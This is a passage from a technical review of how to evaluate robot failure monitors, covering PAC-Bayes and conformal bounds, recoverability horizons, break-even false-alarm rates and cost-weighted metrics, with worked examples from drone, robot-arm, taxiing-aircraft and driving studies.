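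This division makes the bound much weaker when failures are rare. With 200 failures, δ = 5% and a posterior equal to the prior, the second term alone adds at least 0.18 to the measured miss rate if the failures come from 400 runs. If they come from 10,000 runs, as in the running example, it adds at least 1.02, and the bound is useless because no miss rate can exceed 1. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of failures is enough for a given confidence level, but this is true only of the first extra term, not the second. Simple counting gives a bound of 1.5% from 200 fresh failures without a miss, regardless of the number of successful runs.

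### Crashes foreseen by a drone

The main experiment uses a small drone that receives 20 depth images a second. The drone needs half a second to stop, so the predictor has to warn at least ten images before a collision. Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and computed the bound on another 10,000. They used two kinds of obstacle course, one with obstacles at random positions and one with additional obstacles placed where the first ones hid them from view.

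They then flew the drone 15 times in each kind of course. Whenever the predictor stopped the drone, they repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed.

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that crash without a predictor (simulation) | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed bound on total error | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Total error in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
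| Total error on hardware | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Crashes foreseen on hardware | 2 of 2 | 9 of 9 |
| Bound on the miss rate from those crashes | 78% | 28% |

The guarantee is close to the error in simulation, which is good for a bound of this kind. But a total error of 12.8% could consist entirely of misses, which would be about half of all crashes if 25.3% of runs crash. Farid and colleagues address this by also plotting separate bounds for misses and false alarms, and both are close to the measured rates.

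The predictor missed no failures in the hardware tests. But those tests included only eleven crashes, two on one course and nine on the other, and a predictor that misses 10% of crashes would still catch all eleven about 30% of the time.

A second experiment, with a robot arm that picks up mugs, also shows that a small test provides little evidence against a guarantee. For one of three control networks, the bound on total error was 13.0%, and the predictor made four errors in 30 trials on the real arm, or 13.3%. Farid and colleagues suggest that the small number of trials or differences between simulated and real camera images could explain the excess. Chance alone is enough to explain it, since a predictor with an error rate exactly at the bound would average 3.9 errors in 30 trials.

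An engineer with a large test set may get a tighter bound by counting errors than by using the PAC-Bayes theorem. Farid and colleagues measured the drone predictor's miss and false-alarm rates on 20,000 further environments. If the total error of 10.1% comes from the same environments, counting errors bounds the true error rate at about 10.5%, well below the theorem's guarantee of 12.8%. PAC-Bayes is more useful when data are too scarce to set aside a large test set, as they usually are on a physical robot.

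### Choosing an alarm threshold by rank

Conformal calibration takes a finished predictor and chooses its alarm threshold so that one error rate stays below a chosen level. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. To limit false alarms, an engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n successful runs that the predictor has not seen in training.
2. Find the highest score in each run. The monitor raises a false alarm in that run exactly when this peak exceeds the threshold.
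3. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest.
4. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, round (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number k, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest peak.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest peak. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its peak is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 peaks, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Using one peak per run avoids having to assume that frames are independent, and gives a false-alarm rate per episode.

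To limit misses, the engineer sets the threshold from failed runs instead. The engineer takes each run's highest score up to the last moment when an alarm would still be in time. With 99 failed runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth lowest of these scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when a run's score reaches it. A new failure then has a 5% chance of being missed.

With n failures, the smallest miss rate that this method can certify is 1/(n + 1), which requires setting the threshold at the lowest peak. To certify a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, the engineer needs 9,999 failures. With fewer, the only threshold that guarantees that rate is one that always raises an alarm.

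Choosing the threshold in this way protects recall but lowers precision. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use this method for monitors that compare camera images with reference images, for example to recognise when a robot has reached its goal. An image counts as a match if its distance from the reference is within the threshold. For each calibration run they take the largest distance at which the robot really was at the goal, and set the threshold by rank among these distances. In a simple driving simulation, recall rose from 0.83 with the threshold that maximised F1 to 0.93 with the conformal one, while precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79.

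### On average, or for the calibration set at hand

The 5% in these examples is an average over two sources of chance, the new run and the calibration set. Once an engineer has collected 99 failures and set the threshold, the monitor has one true miss rate. That rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets of this size, and above 9% for one in 20.

To illustrate the difference, Farid and colleagues calibrated many conformal predictors for their invented robot, each on its own data, with a 5% limit on the error rate. The average error rate stayed below the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it. The PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, fails for at most a share δ of training sets, and the engineer can choose δ.

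For a single threshold, conformal calibration can offer the same kind of assurance if the engineer picks a stricter rank. With 99 failures, setting the threshold at the second lowest peak instead of the fifth gives 96% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 5%. The lower threshold reduces the average miss rate to 2% but causes more false alarms. The calculation is tractable because a single threshold on a finished score is a very simple setting. Farid and colleagues call such high-probability versions computationally intractable in all but very simple settings.

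With the threshold at the lowest peak, this stricter version gives the rule of three again. A limit of 5% requires 59 failures. A limit of 10⁻⁴ requires about 30,000, whereas 9,999 are enough to meet that limit on average.

The guarantee a manufacturer needs depends on whether its robots share a calibration set. If every site calibrates its own robot, good and bad thresholds balance out across the fleet, and a guarantee on the average error rate may be acceptable. If one calibration set determines the threshold for 1,000 robots, an unlucky set gives all 1,000 a higher error rate than promised.

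### A guarantee for the whole control loop

A low miss rate doesn't make a robot safe if the fallback fails, or if the controller can't cope with errors that raise no alarm. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone address the monitor, the fallback and the controller together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again.

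They begin with a set of tolerated perception errors. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the set contains errors of up to 1.3 metres in distance from the centre line and 7 degrees in heading. The controller must keep the aircraft safe under any error within these limits, and anything outside them counts as a perception failure. A larger set requires more cautious control, while a smaller one makes failures, and therefore alarms, more frequent.

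Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe without its perception system. For the aircraft, these are the states in which it has stopped. At every step, the controller computes an ordinary plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set using only sensors that still work, such as the wheel encoders. Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the robot can continue with the fallback plan it already computed from the last estimate before the alarm.

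A drone simulation shows why the controller has to prepare a fallback before a failure. The drone must cross a road on which it may not land. With the fallback requirement, it slows down before the road until it finds a path from which it could still reach safe ground on the far side. With a second controller, which looks for a landing plan only after the camera has failed, the drone comes down on the road.

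The last part is the threshold. Sinha and colleagues run the system repeatedly and note the first moment in each run at which the perception error leaves the tolerated set. The predictor's score at that moment is the run's only contribution to the calibration, and runs without a perception failure contribute nothing. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes at or before that first moment. If K runs contain a failure and the chosen risk level is δ, then

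probability of a miss, given a failure ≤ δ + 1/(K + 1) + TV.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it compares the distribution of states, estimates and scores at the first failure in the calibration runs with the corresponding distribution in operation. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and can be as large as 1.

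The same sum bounds the probability that the robot breaks a safety constraint at any time during a run. This bound is cautious because it assumes perception fails in every run. If perception failed in only 1% of runs and the miss bound were 5%, the probability of an unsafe run would be at most 0.05%, though an engineer would need separate evidence for the 1%.

### Taxiing through rain and snow

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran it in conditions that could turn to rain, snow or darkness. The predictor's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder was also trained only on clear mornings, so it rebuilt unfamiliar images badly. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

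They calibrated the threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. During calibration, a perfect monitor with access to the true position triggered the fallback. The test used the same controller and mixture of weather. Under these conditions TV is zero. The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk level they tried, and the false-alarm rate was close to zero for risk levels down to 5%.

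At a risk level of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. If this result covers all 900 test runs, the rule of three puts the probability of leaving the runway below about 0.33% per run, a much tighter bound than the guaranteed 10%. More than 80% of the runs in which the fallback stopped the aircraft would otherwise have ended in a failure, and the other stops were unnecessary for safety.

Even if perception had failed in all 100 calibration runs, 1/(K + 1) would be about 1%, and no choice of δ could bring the bound below that. To certify a bound of 10⁻⁴, Sinha and colleagues would have needed at least 9,999 runs with a perception failure.

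### From a few per cent to one in 10,000

For the levels in these studies, a few hundred to a few thousand runs are often enough. The limit in the harm example is far beyond them:

| Evidence | Error rate it bounds | Level in the study | Data needed for 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, as for Yang and Wang's monitor | Misses | 19% | 30,000 failures without a miss |
| PAC-Bayes, Farid and colleagues | Misses and false alarms together | 12.8% | About 700 million runs |
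| Conformal calibration, Sinha and colleagues | Misses, averaged over calibration sets | 5% to 10% | 9,999 failures |

A guarantee on selective risk has the same problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), choose a threshold that keeps this risk below a set limit with high confidence. On ImageNet, they guaranteed an error of at most 2% while accepting almost 60% of the images, counting a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. In the running example, however, accepting every episode would already meet a 2% limit. The harm target allows about one missed failure in a million hours, and showing directly that this target is met still takes three million hours without a miss.

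All of these methods assume that future runs resemble the test runs. Counting and PAC-Bayes require independent runs from one unchanging distribution. Conformal calibration needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, but a change in the weather breaks that too. Sinha and colleagues use TV to measure how much such changes weaken the guarantee, but they note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, a TV of 0.01 would be 100 times too large. The monitor, the perception network and the controller must also stay unchanged, since retraining can change which failures the monitor misses.

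The quickest way to collect 30,000 failures is to provoke them with artificial fog, dirty lenses or a simulator. But provoked failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, and a bound from them covers natural failures only if the two kinds are alike. Farid and colleagues describe the difficulty of collecting enough failures as a general limit of statistical methods. The most reliable control network in their tests succeeded in about 87.5% of runs, and they expect that testing a network that succeeds in 99.9% would take a very large number of runs unless an engineer can assume more about it.

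One such assumption is that two monitors miss failures independently. If each misses 1% of failures and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one failure in 10,000, and 299 failures without a miss would be enough to test each monitor. But if both miss the same failures, the pair is no better than one monitor alone. To check whether the misses are related, an engineer has to take the failures that one monitor missed and count how many the other catches. With a miss rate of 1%, collecting 299 missed failures would take about 29,900 failures in total.

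## Scoring alarms by their effect on the system

A monitor with a low miss rate can still leave a robot unprotected if the alarms come too late for the fallback to work. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. Recall and false-alarm rates leave out both effects, so some researchers score an alarm together with the response it triggers.

### Alarms that come before the failure

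The stricter count of early alarms in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* is early recall, the share of failed runs in which the detection time is no later than the failure time. The detection time is when the score first reaches the threshold. The failure time is when the mistake that ruins the run becomes apparent or, if there is no single mistake, when a human operator would take over. If a monitor warns in 90 of 100 failed runs but only 40 of those warnings come in time, its recall is 90% and its early recall is 40%.

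The study averages early recall over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, on the grounds that higher rates are impractical. A monitor that picked runs at random and raised the alarm at the first step would score 20% on this measure. The study's own monitor reads the internal activity of the network that controls the robot arm. In one set of simulated tasks, it scored about 68% on tasks it had seen in training and 39% on skills it had not. On an unseen task with a physical arm, it scored 26%, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. Both of these figures varied by more than ten percentage points between test splits, so the one-point difference is little evidence that the study's monitor is better.

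The study also looked for thresholds that would guarantee both a minimum early recall and a maximum false-alarm rate. For false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, the procedure found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test set-ups. Where it found one, the two guarantees implied a minimum precision of 58% to 71%, depending on the limit. But 58% of all runs in that data set failed, so the lowest minimum does not ensure that a run with an alarm is more likely to fail than an average run.

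Early recall depends heavily on the failure time, which a language model estimated from videos of the runs. If the robot did nothing wrong but was too slow, the failure time is the end of the run, and any alarm counts as early. An alarm at the failure time also counts as early, even though a fallback needs time to act. Farid and colleagues' drone, for example, needed half a second to stop. An evaluator has to try the response to find out whether an alarm came in time.

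### Replaying a run from a saved moment

*RESCUE* does this in simulation, with two networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. For each run, the procedure is as follows:

1. Let the robot work normally, and save the complete state of the simulator and the control network every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state, apply a response, and let the run go on until the robot succeeds or reaches the original limit of 220 steps.
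3. Repeat this 4 to 16 times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and estimate the chance of success.

The study tried two responses. "Continue" lets the control network carry on. "Recover" is a fixed script in which the arm freezes, puts down anything it is gripping and pulls back before the network takes over again. The study ran 128,340 replays of these responses from 10,083 saved states.

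A moment is recoverable if at least one available response has an estimated success chance of 50% or more. The estimate errs on the low side when there are few repeats, so two successes in four are not enough. The recoverability horizon is the last recoverable moment in the run:

H = the largest t for which max over responses a of P(success | state at t, a) ≥ 0.5.

The first control network, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 66 of 481 runs on a benchmark with altered scenes:

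| Available responses | Failed runs with a recoverable moment | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 | step 44 |
| Recover | 33 | step 64 |
| Either | 34 | step 64 |

In the other 32 failed runs, neither response would have worked often enough at any saved moment. Even a perfect predictor could not have reliably rescued those runs with these responses, but it could have saved time by ending them early.

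The horizon depends on the response as well as the robot's situation. When the researchers weakened the control network by adding noise to its movements, the script did worse than continuing. The number of failed runs with a recoverable moment fell from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one. The chance of recovery can also fall and later rise during a run, as the script's did in 8 of 20 failed runs that the researchers examined more closely.

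The horizon can also pass without any visible mistake. In runs where these events occurred, the horizon under "Continue" typically came 7 steps after the arm first tried to grasp the object and 34 steps before a later drop. If a labeller chose the drop as the failure time, an alarm just before it would count towards early recall, even though the robot had lost its last good chance of finishing unaided long before.

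All the real monitors in the study raised most of their alarms after the "Continue" horizon. But the horizon often comes so early that an alarm at a random time would also be late in about 73% of recoverable failures, so an evaluator has to compare a monitor's timing with that of random alarms on the same runs.

### How many false alarms a reset can pay for

Recoverability shows whether a response can work, but not whether it is worth the time and effort. *RESCUE* assesses this for a simpler response, in which an alarm ends the attempt, someone resets the scene and the robot starts again. Each reset counts as a penalty of 1, and running time adds a penalty scaled so that a typical successful attempt adds 0.1.

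A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so an alarm on it saves only the remaining running time. A false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded, which adds a reset and at least one new attempt. The savings and the extra costs are equal at the break-even false-alarm rate

f* = p / (1 − p) × d·c·(T − t_d) / (1 + C − c·(T_s − t_f)).

The study's simplest monitor raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time. For this monitor and OpenVLA-OFT, the values are:

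| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of attempts that fail | 0.1372 |
| d | recall | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one step | 0.1 / 97 |
| T | length of a failed attempt | 220 steps |
| t_d | average time of an alarm on a failure | step 133.0 |
| C | cost of completing a task from a new attempt, without a monitor | 0.2972 |
| T_s | average length that the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116.0 steps |
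| t_f | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |

A caught failure saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241 resets, which cancels the savings from about 14 caught failures. The break-even rate is

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 ≈ 1.01%.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, but the rate on test data was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 failures, saving 10.8 resets, and raise about 63 false alarms, adding 77.7 resets. The net increase of 66.8 resets over 800 completed tasks is 0.0835 resets per task, which matches the excess the paper reports (95% interval 0.029 to 0.139). For the second control network, π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was only 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

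Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only between 2.8% and 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and between 2.0% and 2.4% for π0.5. An average of early recall over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40% gives at most about a twelfth of its weight to rates below break-even.

### Good detection scores and higher costs

*RESCUE* then tests whether the usual metrics would have revealed the problem. It applies five detection and timing metrics to 15 combinations of monitor and condition, covering five kinds of monitor. Three of the metrics are versions of AUROC, one combines accuracy with detection time, and one measures how often an alarm comes before the recoverability horizon. A monitor passes if its 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the better side of a reference value.

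The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests, including all 15 that used AUROC over whole runs. When the researchers instead compared the cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never intervening, none of the 15 passed. The 75 results are not independent, because the metrics overlap and so do the test sets. But they show that an engineer could choose a monitor by its AUROC and find that acting on its alarms costs more than never intervening.

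Run length explains some of the high AUROCs. Every failed run in the study lasted the full 220 steps, while successful runs usually ended sooner, so a score that only counted elapsed steps reached an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC of the monitor that detects when the arm has stopped fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when its score was limited to an early part of each run.

Another monitor ranked failures well, but its threshold did not carry over to new tasks. It had the 26.5% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, against a target of 5%. Acting on its alarms added about 0.5 resets per completed task. A timer that stopped every unfinished attempt at step 168 added 0.004, and the interval around that estimate includes zero.

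Beating random alarms is too easy a test for a monitor. Five of the 15 combinations scored better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a deliberately reversed version of one monitor, in all four of its tests. The reversed version must have done so for some reason other than recognising failures.

Responding to alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut their excess cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, depending on the monitor, but did not make them clearly worthwhile. Choosing each threshold to minimise cost resulted in no alarms on the test data in five of eight cases. The best of the other three thresholds reduced cost by about 0.006 resets per task, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

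These results come from a simulator in which nothing breaks and every failure is a timeout. The costs are also assumptions, although the first monitor still lost money when the researchers varied the price of running time tenfold. The harm-per-hour formula has a similar structure but counts chances of injury instead, so it could favor the monitor. At its actual false-alarm rate, the first monitor would break even if each caught failure saved the equivalent of 0.64 resets, and saved time already accounts for 0.09 of that. If an accident were as bad as 1,000 resets and unnecessary resets were harmless, the monitor would only have to prevent one accident for every 1,800 failures it caught.

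Monitoring can also help when failures are common. With a weakened control network, using one monitor led to fewer resets per task than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest reduction, 0.043 resets per task, came when 34% of attempts failed. At that failure rate, the factor p / (1 − p) in the break-even formula is 0.52, more than three times its value for the unweakened network.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

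Resets are a natural unit for a robot arm but not for a car or a drone. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a more general method. The evaluator gives each outcome a safety score, such as −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a mission score, such as the share of time the robot spends working. Three differences between average scores then describe the monitor:

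- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it;
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor;
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that existed without the monitor.

In the simplest version, every missed failure counts as one unit of hazard. Predictor A catches 170 failures, misses 30 and raises 490 false alarms in 10,000 episodes, so its safety gain is 0.017, its residual hazard is 0.003 and its availability cost is 0.049. Dividing the safety gain by the prevalence gives recall. This version therefore adds no information beyond the four outcome counts.

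The measures become more useful when the scores describe consequences. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 failures would lead to a collision without an alarm, and that A misses 12 of those 20. Suppose also that some unnecessary stops cause a collision:

| Hazard counted, per 10,000 episodes | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Hazard without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failures | 170 | 30 | 200 |
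| Collisions, if false alarms are harmless | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Collisions, if one false alarm in 100 causes one | 3.1 | 16.9 | 20 |
| Collisions, if one false alarm in 50 causes one | −1.8 | 21.8 | 20 |

The monitor catches 85% of failures in every row. In the last row, its false alarms cause more collisions than its correct alarms prevent.

Guerin and colleagues found large differences of this kind in two experiments. In the first, a simulated car drives down a street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and looks for detections that appear too suddenly to be plausible. If it raises an alarm, the car stops and the run ends. The researchers simulated 53 runs with smoke, glare, noise and other disturbances.

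| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Scored by accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored by frame, the monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little loss of driving time. In the actual runs, however, it prevented only about four of eight accidents, and the car lost most of its driving time because a single alarm is enough to stop it for the rest of a 220-frame run. With so few accidents, the share prevented is very uncertain, but the loss of driving time is too large to be explained by chance.

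In the second experiment, a drone must choose an emergency landing zone from a camera image. A monitor checks the candidate zones at higher resolution and rejects any that contain a road or building. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when each candidate was scored separately, but only about a third when the score was based on where the drone would finally land. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be over a road. Wrongly rejecting a safe zone can therefore be dangerous, and the score for individual candidates doesn't account for that danger.

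### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply the three measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, so the residual hazard without a monitor is 0.202.

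The study compares three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the range the system was designed for. The second looks for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges in the image. The third looks for unusual activity inside the network. The last column of the table gives the safety gain that rejecting the same number of images at random would produce on average:

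| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Network activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images the network had handled correctly, an availability cost of about 0.3. Because they rejected so many images of both kinds, the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Most of the safety gain comes from rejecting 41% of all images, not from recognising the errors. Only the monitor of network activity did much better than random rejection, with almost twice the safety gain.

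Dario and colleagues rightly emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But random rejection with three independent monitors would show much the same pattern. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

A low residual hazard can be just as misleading on its own. In a second experiment, adding mild noise to the images raised the network's error rate to 32%. The monitor of image statistics reduced the residual hazard to zero by rejecting 99.8% of the images.

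The study scores each image separately and does not simulate a landing, so it does not show how the alarms would affect one. It counts an image as an error if the predicted box overlaps too little with the real runway, even if the pilot or autopilot could cope with the difference. Its "hazard" is therefore the network's error rate under a strict standard.

### Alarms only for errors that affect the plan

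Many of a robot's perception errors don't affect its safety at the time. A car that fails to detect a parked vehicle on a side street can usually drive on safely. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when an error makes the car's planned motion substantially more dangerous.

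The monitor starts from a disagreement between sensors, such as an obstacle that the radar detects and the camera does not. It then constructs an alternative scene that includes the obstacle. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for each scene, given the car's current plan, and the monitor calculates a risk in each future from the distance, speed and direction of other road users. Let A be the risk in the scene the car perceives and B the risk in the alternative scene. The monitor estimates

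P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous when the perceived one is not. The limit θ is not a fixed number. In the version with the best results, it is the level that A stays below 99% of the time, so it rises in dense traffic, where some risk is normal. The monitor raises an alarm if a lower confidence bound on the probability exceeds 90%.

Antonante and colleagues designed 100 scenarios in a driving simulator, each with at least one perception failure. Without intervention, 24 of them ended in a collision. The monitor warned in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the other 76, for a recall of 92% and a precision of 81%. On average, the first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision. An older method, which assumes that other drivers may try to collide with the car, warned of one more collision but also raised alarms in about 71 of the 76 scenarios without a collision.

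The monitor's score depends heavily on the choice of positive class. All 100 scenarios contain a perception failure, so the monitor would have a recall of only 27% if it were scored as an ordinary failure predictor. An evaluator who used that figure would reject the monitor for ignoring harmless errors, even though its designers meant it to ignore them.

The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the task, which is finding out what the car has missed. Antonante and colleagues built the alternative scenes from the true positions and speeds of all road users, with a little noise added, so the monitor already had nearly correct information. On a real road, another sensor would have to supply it. The test is also small, with two misses in 24 collisions, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 24%. The researchers chose the best of several settings using the same scenarios.

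### Counting severe failures separately

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary failure predictor but gives severe failures more weight. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision. High-severity recall is the share of near misses and collisions that the predictor catches. The cost detection rate is the total cost of the failures it catches divided by the total cost of all failures.

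Ferzana tested this on a simulated wheeled robot. An ordinarily trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.943 but missed 15% of the severe failures. Giving severe failures more weight in training raised recall on them from 85.1% to 98.5%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 14% to 33% and slightly lowered AUROC, so at least part of the improvement came from raising more alarms.

A more elaborate version increased the weights further when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensors. Recall rose to 99.8%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. When Ferzana set both weighted versions to a false-alarm rate of about 33%, their high-severity recalls were 98.4% and 98.6%. The elaborate weights had mostly moved the operating point, which lowering the threshold would also have done.

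The main simulation had no collisions, so all of its severe failures were near misses. In a second simulation, which did have collisions, the elaborate version caught 98.4% of them, compared with 96.6% for the simpler weights. However, its false-alarm rate was 80%, compared with 41% for the simpler weights. Ferzana considers the higher rate defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

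With high-severity recall, a predictor can no longer make up for missed collisions by catching many harmless detours. However, severe failures are rarer than failures in general, so the sample is smaller and the bounds from finite data are weaker. Like ordinary recall, high-severity recall also needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms.

### Who chooses the weights

The main objection to all these scores is that the evaluator chooses the weights. Ferzana describes the 1:5:25 ratio as a matter of engineering judgement and also tries 1:2:5. Switching between them can reverse a comparison. Suppose monitor A misses 10 collisions and monitor B misses 40 near misses. Under 1:5:25, their weighted misses total 250 and 200, so B is better. Under 1:2:5, the totals are 50 and 80, so A is better. A researcher who knows the results could pick the ratio that favours a new method.

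Defenders of cost-based scores reply that the standard metrics also weight errors, though the weights are less explicit. Guerin and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of test and metric contains assumptions about safety that are rarely stated. Ferzana objects that accuracy, precision and F1 weight every error equally, whether it leads to a detour or a crash.

The weighting in F1 is odder than that. F1 is twice the number of caught failures divided by the number of failures plus the number of alarms. If a monitor catches one more failure at the price of k more false alarms, F1 improves only if

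k < 2/F1 − 1.

Predictor A has an F1 of 0.40 at its corner point, so catching one more failure offsets about four false alarms in its score. Predictor B has an F1 of 0.17, so catching one more failure offsets almost eleven. This ratio depends on the predictor's current F1, not on the damage a missed failure would cause.

AUROC weights errors too. It gives recall levels from 0 to 10% the same weight as those from 90% to 100%, and a missed pedestrian the same weight as a missed parked car if both count as failures. An engineer probably wouldn't choose either weighting for a robot that must catch nearly every dangerous failure.

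This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The weights in AUROC may be unsuitable, but they are the same in every paper, and a researcher cannot adjust them after seeing the results. Evaluators who choose their own weights need a similar safeguard. They can fix the weights before the test, report results for a range of values, as *RESCUE* does for the weight on running time, and publish the number of missed failures at each level of severity so that others can apply their own weights.

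An evaluator can also report a monitor's break-even point without assigning values to caught failures or false alarms. In 1,000 attempts, the first monitor in *RESCUE* caught about 121 failures and raised about 63 false alarms, so it is worth using if the benefit of catching a failure is more than 0.52 times the loss from a false alarm. In the simulator this ratio was only 0.07, too low to justify using the monitor, but an engineer whose robot can break things or hurt people can work out the ratio for that robot and compare it with 0.52.
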